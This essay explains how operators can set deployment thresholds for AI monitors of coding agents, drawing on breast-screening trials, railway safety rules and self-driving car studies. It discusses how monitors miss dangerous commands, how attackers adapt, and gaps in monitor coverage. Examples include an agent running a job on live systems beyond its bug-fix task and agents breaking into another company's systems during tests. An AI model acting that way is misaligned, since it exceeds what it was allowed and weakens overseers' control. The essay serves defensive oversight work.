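AI-supported mammography screening narrowly passed its comparison with standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20. With a tenth as many women and the same ratio, the interval would have reached about 2.2 and the method would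 have failed, so a new method cannot pass such a trial merely because the trial was too small to detect harm.

A trial of AI-supported mammography screening found 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore does not establish the 12% reduction in later diagnoses announced in the press release reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

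Screening with AI support found 338 cancers, compared with 262 under double reading, with almost the same false alarm rate and 44% fewer readings. Gommers and colleagues report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. But finding 76 more cancers led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. So most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

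The margin allowed a 20% increase in interval cancers. For every 100,000 women, that would mean about 35 more of these cancers, while AI support saves about 92,000 readings. The researchers were in effect prepared to risk one more interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved. Anyone who considers that a bad trade-off should want a smaller margin, which would have required a larger trial.

A margin can also look stricter than it is. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's AI with the first human reader on 115,973 scans from Britain's National Health Service, using a 5% margin. The AI caught more cancers (54.1% against 43.7%) and cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% against 95.2%), a difference well within the margin. But its false alarm rate was almost a fifth higher than the human reader's (5.7% against 4.8%),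 and the margin would have allowed it to be roughly double.

A human miss rate also depends heavily on how researchers count. By the two studies' figures, Swedish double readers missed 26% of cancers and British first readers missed 56%. Much of the gap is probably because the British study followed women for 39 months, which left more time for cancers to appear, and judged one reader instead of two.

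### Railways and the system as a whole

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). A new system must carry no more total risk than an equivalent existing one. The comparison is between whole systems, so a metro operator that replaces drivers with software can offset any new risk from the software with the lives saved by new platform doors. For coding agents, following this rule would mean comparing a monitor and its backups and access restrictions with a person and the backups and access restrictions around them.

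GAMAB allows one kind of risk to rise if another falls by more, so Koopman's objection applies to it too. It also requires the new system only to match the old one. British safety law requires operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A coding monitor that easily outperformed tired users would satisfy GAMAB, but under ALARP its operator would still have to add a cheap check for folders that lead to live files.

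A German rule, minimum endogenous mortality, sets an absolute limit. Children and young teenagers, the age group least likely to die, have a death rate of about 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system may add no more than a twentieth of that to anyone's risk of dying, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

For technical equipment whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, European Union rules also set a target of at most one such failure per billion hours of operation. Nobody can verify this by observation, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components and the way the design combines them. No comparable method exists for a language model, whose errors do not come from parts that wear out at known rates. A regulator could impose the same target on a monitor, but the supplier would have no credible way to show that the monitor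 met it.

### How much safer the public wants machines to be

In surveys, people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. In 2019 Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. They told some that the risk came from self-driving cars and others that it came from human drivers. Respondents found self-driving cars as tolerable as human-driven ones only if the self-driving cars were four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

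Waymo's cars are between five and six times as safe as average drivers when measured by injury crashes, so they would meet the lower demand if it applied to those crashes. They would not meet the higher demand on any measure in the table.

Across three studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found that people were reluctant to use self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. The researchers attributed this partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who really is safer than most drivers would be right to reject a car that is only slightly better than average. But far more people believe this about themselves than can be correct. The researchers also attributed the reluctance to algorithm aversion, which laboratory studies find less consistently.

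The British government's research suggests that the wording of the standard matters. In six public workshops, participants were more willing to accept "careful and competent" once they understood that it was higher than average. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported that standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one and others because they doubted cars could meet it. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

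Stated preferences are better evidence of what will cause an outcry than of which standard is best. Respondents could ask for a car 100 times as safe without giving anything up. Many might have settled for less if they had been told that reaching this level would take 20 years, and how many people would die on the roads in the meantime. In the study by Liu and colleagues, each person also saw only one kind of vehicle, so nobody had to justify holding the two kinds to different standards.

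In practice, people seem more relaxed about the risk, since enough of them pay to ride in Waymo's cars to keep the cars busy in five urban areas. But pedestrians don't choose the risk as passengers do, so demand for rides cannot show that everyone affected has accepted it.

### Where AI monitors differ

Failures in these fields come to light eventually. An injured driver usually goes to hospital, and a missed cancer that grows appears in a national register. A monitor's miss may never be noticed, particularly if the agent leaked data or planted a subtle flaw in a program.

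Finding a monitor's failures is harder than collecting enough cases. MASAI's conclusion was based on 175 interval cancers, or about 90 in each group. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a monitor misses 17% of those, it will miss about 90 in roughly 530,000 commands, which a large supplier can collect quickly. But someone would then have to find those 90 among more than half a million approved commands. For disasters that threaten only once in a million commands, the supplier would need about 530 million commands to get the same number of misses.

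Cars and scanners also face few opponents who study how to defeat them. Tumours do not adapt to a hospital's new software, so a miss rate from one year is a fair guide to the next. Attackers, however, respond to a monitor, especially one that many companies use. A trial at a few sites might attract no serious attacks, so the miss rate it measures could be accurate during the trial but far below the actual rate a year after general release.

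The systems that monitors check also change quickly. MASAI tested one version of one AI product, and its main result appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman enrolled. Breast tissue had not changed in that time, but when the British researchers installed Google's system at 12 sites, the scans still differed enough from the earlier ones to require a new cut-off. Koopman similarly argues that any update to a car's software can weaken the evidence from earlier miles.

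With coding agents, both the agent and its monitor change. A new agent may make fewer mistakes, or kinds of mistakes the monitor has never encountered, and the supplier may replace the monitor in the same month. A three-year trial of auto mode would produce a precise miss rate, but for a monitor and an agent no longer in use. Even an annual review, like the one Britain plans for its self-driving fleet, would combine results from several versions.

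## How to set a deployment threshold

Companies have released AI monitors after short tests rather than long trials, and they judged the results by criteria they wrote themselves.

Anthropic spent several months testing whether auto mode was "as safe or safer" than an average user clicking through prompts, and reports that it matched or beat manual review on every measure. This threshold requires auto mode to do at least as well as people, but that is a low standard because Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. Anthropic does not apply the threshold to high-stakes changes to live systems, which it still advises people to review themselves.

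Meta sets a higher bar for AI moderation. A model takes over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing system in all of Meta's tests. This gets harder as the number of tests grows, since a model with a 90% chance of outperforming the system in each test would do so in 20 independent tests only 12% of the time. Meta also compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If Meta counts those reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, a model can't outscore them, even when it is right and they are wrong. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

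Trębacz and colleagues give no figure that OpenAI's Auto-review had to reach. They write that it did well enough on tests of dangerous actions for OpenAI to use it internally, but warn that it guarantees nothing. They don't expect future monitors of this kind to offer firm guarantees either, so an operator that needs one has to get it from another protection.

None of the three companies sets a limit on how much harm may get through, so operators have to set their own. An operator should write its limits down before it sees any test results, because afterwards it is easy to choose limits that the monitor already meets.

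### Measure the real alternative

The operator first has to establish who, if anyone, would review the commands if there were no monitor. If developers would review them by answering prompts, the operator should test those developers in sessions of normal length, with their usual deadlines and tools.

People and the monitor should judge the same commands. Otherwise, a difference in their miss rates may only mean that one had easier cases. When a command's danger depends on whether it was permitted, the person who wrote the request should say what they meant to allow before anyone knows the monitor's decision.

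Experts need testing too, and a perfect score on a small test can be misleading. An engineer who misses 14% of dangerous commands would still catch 20 planted commands out of 20 about one time in 20.

### Fix the false alarm rate before comparing misses

If an operator's engineers miss 10% of dangerous commands, whether a monitor misses fewer can depend on its setting. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode's fast filter missed 6.6% and the full pipeline missed 17%, so only the fast filter would do better than the engineers. But the fast filter also blocks 8.5% of harmless commands, and the engineers would probably miss fewer dangerous commands too if they refused that many harmless ones.

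The operator should therefore decide what false-alarm rate it will accept, tune the monitor to that rate, and only then compare misses. If a developer's agents run 500 harmless commands a day and the developer will accept two false alarms, the limit is 0.4%. The full pipeline just meets that limit, while the fast filter would raise more than 40 false alarms a day.

A monitor is easier to tune if it gives a score instead of a yes or no, because the operator can then set the threshold instead of accepting the supplier's. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 models rated the severity of failures in 2,904 records of coding sessions, from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). The researchers had inserted the failures into real sessions. With scores like these, an operator can choose to flag everything rated 7 or above, or lower the threshold to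 5.

A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. In one session, an agent assigned to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full data-processing job on live systems. In another, an agent saved a website access token that was public by design.

| Session | Reference score | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a job on live systems | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Saved a public token | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

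With a cut-off of 7, GPT-5.5 flags both sessions and the other two models flag neither. With a cut-off of 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini flag only the serious one. No cut-off separates the two sessions for GPT-5.5. An operator that replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 and kept the cut-off at 7 would no longer be alerted to the job on live systems.

Apollo Research also found that averaging the scores of different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, because harsh and lenient raters partly cancel out. Models were judged on how well they agreed with reference scores from other AI models, which were told which failure the researchers had inserted. The researchers checked those reference scores by hand and agreed with 99 out of 100. Only 45 of the 2,904 sessions had a reference score of 10, so there is the least evidence about the most damaging failures.

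### How many dangerous cases a test needs

Auto mode's 17% miss rate in March came from 9 misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. At 9%, the monitor would be slightly better than engineers who miss 10%, and at 30% it would miss three times as much. The false alarm rate is much more certain, at between about 0.3% and 0.5%, because it came from 10,000 commands. Since harmless commands are plentiful, operators will usually know a monitor's false alarm rate more precisely than its miss rate.

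A test without any misses does not show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of getting through n dangerous cases without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, which gives a simple rule:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / n

If auto mode had caught all 52 cases, its true miss rate could still have been about 6%. Showing that a monitor misses less than 0.1% of dangerous cases takes about 3,000 such cases if it catches them all, and more if it misses any.

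| To show a miss rate below | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |

Good monitors can fail such a test by bad luck. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit in the last row, would get through 3,000 cases without a miss only about 22% of the time. An operator that wants such a monitor to have a good chance of passing needs a larger test that allows a few misses.

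The rule also assumes the cases are independent. Suppose a supplier writes 20 kinds of dangerous command and makes 150 variants of each. If the monitor either catches every variant of a kind or misses them all, the 3,000 cases provide only about as much evidence as 20 independent ones. Even if the monitor caught all 3,000, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

### Planted cases and their weakness

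If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, testers would have to search about three million commands to collect 3,000 real examples. They therefore usually plant dangerous commands in records of ordinary sessions instead.

The main weakness is that planted cases may not resemble real ones. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. An operator with a 1% limit on missed attacks could have passed or failed that monitor depending on the test set. Adding more cases of the same kind would only have measured the wrong rate more precisely.

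An operator can reduce this problem by taking some cases from its own incidents and near misses and asking several teams to write the rest separately. The operator doesn't know which of these sets is closest to real use, so it should judge the monitor by its worst result across them.

Real cases that people happened to notice are a poor test of a monitor. OpenAI has reported that its after-the-fact monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, this result is little evidence that the monitor catches the rest.

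Auditing commands that a monitor approved also works badly when danger is rare. Suppose an expert reads 3,000 approved commands and finds nothing wrong. If one command in 10,000 was dangerous, a monitor that approved everything would pass this audit about three times in four. The audit is still worth doing because it can reveal kinds of danger that nobody thought to plant.

### Set a margin and an absolute limit

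The operator then sets a non-inferiority margin, as in the breast screening trial. The margin is how much worse the monitor may be than the operator's current reviewers. If those reviewers miss 86% of dangerous commands, the margin should be zero, because there is no good reason to accept a monitor that does even worse. If the monitor would replace an expert who misses 5%, the time saved might justify a slightly higher miss rate, but a margin of five percentage points would let the miss rate double.

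An operator needs more test cases to show that a monitor is within a small margin of human performance than to show that it is within a large one. Suppose a monitor and an engineer each miss 5% of dangerous commands, and both miss the same 1%. To have an 80% chance of showing that the monitor is no more than two percentage points worse, the operator needs about 1,200 dangerous cases. A margin of one point requires about 4,900. When a new version replaces the monitor, the operator should compare it with the original human reviewers, not the previous version, so that small losses don't add up across versions.

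The absolute limit is for harm that nobody can undo, such as leaking customer data or destroying the only copy of a file. The operator decides how often it could bear such a loss and works backwards:

highest acceptable miss rate = losses tolerated per year / irreversible commands expected per year

Suppose agents propose 100 commands a year that would do irreversible harm, and the operator will accept one such loss every ten years. The monitor's miss rate can then be at most 0.1 / 100, or 0.1%, which takes 3,000 test cases without a miss to demonstrate. Few operators could run that test. It is often easier to make the harm reversible. If reliable backups reduced the 100 irreversible commands to one, the acceptable miss rate would rise to 10%, and about 30 test cases without a miss would be enough.

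The limit has to be tighter when many sites share one monitor and simultaneous failures would do disproportionate harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, the limit fell from 10% to about 1%, so the supplier would need about 300 clean cases instead of 30.

### What to escalate and what to rule out

Escalation means passing a case to a person or a stronger check. Bachar and colleagues do this for online content by choosing the cut-off that gives the lowest combined cost of errors and human reviews on a set of trial cases. Their calculation assumes that the person always corrects the model's mistake, but people reviewing commands often don't. If p is the probability that a command is dangerous, r is the share of dangerous commands the person catches, C_M is the cost of a miss and C_R is the cost of a review, then a command that the monitor would otherwise allow should go to a person when:

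p × r × C_M > C_R

If a review takes five minutes, the reviewer catches 95% of dangerous commands and each one that runs wastes 40 hours, the operator should escalate any command with more than about a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If the reviewer catches only half, the threshold rises to about 0.4%. An operator who sets the threshold very low can't expect the catch rate to stay the same, because reviewers who get too many requests tend to approve them with less care.

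The rule depends on how accurately the monitor estimates p. In Hu's tests of content moderation, all six general-purpose models were overconfident. A simple statistical correction made their stated confidence at least 2.8 times as accurate, but it could not change which cases they were most confident about, and a model that is most confident about its worst mistakes will not escalate them. Sending the least confident half of cases to people lowered the error rate on the rest for every model, though some improved much more than others.

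It also helps to know why a monitor is unsure. Bachar and colleagues have the model indicate whether it lacks evidence or lacks a clear rule. When a monitor lacks evidence about a command, it may not need a person to supply it. For example, auto mode now receives the current state of the project's files before judging a command that could discard unsaved work. If it is unclear what the user allowed, someone has to ask the user. That is impossible when an agent runs unattended, so Claude Code stops such a run after too many blocks. An operator that leaves agents running overnight has to choose between delays and having someone on call.

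Some actions are too dangerous to leave to any reviewer's judgement. Auto mode has an absolute rule against sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to send one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But the monitor still has to recognise that a command would send a secret, and it can miss some. Restricting the agent's access is safer. If the agent's account cannot write to the live database or reach the backups, the agent cannot damage them even if the monitor approves every command. The operator should check that access restrictions prevent each kind of intolerable harm in this way.

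### Coverage and retesting

For after-the-fact monitoring, GovAI asks companies to publish the share of agents' output that they monitor in each kind of use, the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the delay before detection. It also asks them to make planted attacks resemble real ones. Multiplying the first three figures gives the share of all attacks that the system catches, because attacks in unmonitored output are missed. If a company monitors 90% of output, 80% of planted attacks in that output reach a reviewer, and the reviewer escalates 90% of those, then about 35% of attacks get past the whole system, even though no single stage misses more than 20%.

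Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, spent three weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal monitoring for the evaluation group METR. They estimated that 75–94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If dangerous actions were equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, a monitor that covered 75% of traffic and caught 90% of the dangerous actions it read would catch about 68% of all dangerous actions.

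Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that high coverage of one kind of activity can hide a gap in another. Their example is OpenAI's monitors that read agents' reasoning, which did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An operator should therefore measure coverage separately for the agents that could do the most harm.

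Test results also go out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening in new models. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to assess AI companies' internal monitoring continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes.

Most operators cannot repeat a full test after every update, but they can run a smaller one to detect large increases in the miss rate. With 200 planted cases, an operator would almost certainly notice if a monitor's miss rate rose from 11% to 20%, though it would usually overlook a rise to 13%. If the smaller test shows an increase, the operator can return to the old version or escalate more cases until it has run the full test. Human reviewers need retesting too. As agents improve, reviewers see fewer dangerous commands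 and may become less attentive, so an old human baseline can overstate their current accuracy and make a new monitor look worse than it is.

### One monitor, two verdicts

Suppose a hospital group is considering one monitor for two jobs. In the first, agents write internal scheduling tools, which hold no patient data and have backups that the agents cannot reach. In the second, agents propose changes to the live database of patient records. For each job, the group tests the monitor and its current reviewers on the same 400 dangerous commands and 10,000 harmless ones. The group has capped false alarms at 0.5%, and the monitor's rate is 0.4% for both jobs. For simplicity, its miss rate is also the same for both. All the figures are invented.

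| | Scheduling tools | Patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Current reviewer | Developers clicking through prompts | An engineer who reads every change |
| Current reviewer's misses | 300 of 400 (75%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Monitor's misses | 44 of 400 (11%) | 44 of 400 (11%) |
| Margin | None | 2 percentage points |
| Commands per year | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| Dangerous commands per year | 500 | 20 |

For the scheduling tools, the monitor would miss about 55 dangerous commands a year, compared with the developers' 375. If each miss takes two hours to repair, that is 110 hours of repairs instead of 750. Even if the monitor's miss rate were about 14%, the top of its confidence interval, repairs would take only 144 hours. The damage is reversible, so the absolute limit does not apply. The group should use the monitor and drop the prompts.

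For the patient records, the monitor fails the comparison. Its miss rate is six points higher than the engineer's, with a confidence interval of about 2.5 to 9.5 points, so even the low end of the interval exceeds the two-point margin.

The group will accept one permanent loss of patient data every 20 years. The engineer would let through about one dangerous change a year and the monitor about two, so neither would meet that limit without backups. The group needs backups whatever it decides about the monitor. Suppose it installs them, and restoring the data fails one time in 50.

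| Reviewer, with backups | Misses per year | Permanent loss, best estimate | Permanent loss, if the miss rate is at the top of its interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 2.2 | once in 23 years | once in 17 years |
| Engineer alone | 1 | once in 50 years | once in 33 years |
| Both must approve | 0.3 | once in 167 years | once in 77 years |

The last row assumes that the engineer and the monitor missed the same 6 of the 400 commands. The monitor alone seems to meet the limit, but the test was too small to confirm it. The engineer meets the limit either way.

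Every miss also takes the records offline while staff restore them, even when no data is lost. Adding the monitor as a second reviewer would prevent about 0.7 of these outages a year but add about eight false alarms. Keeping the engineer takes about 333 hours a year, at ten minutes per change, and prevents about 1.9 more outages than using the monitor alone. That is about 175 hours for each outage prevented, which is probably worthwhile when an outage could delay treatment. The group should keep the engineer and require the monitor's approval as well.

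If agents propose ten times as many changes and the group still has one engineer working the same hours, the engineer will have one minute for each change. The group should then repeat the test, because an engineer working at that speed may miss more than the monitor does.
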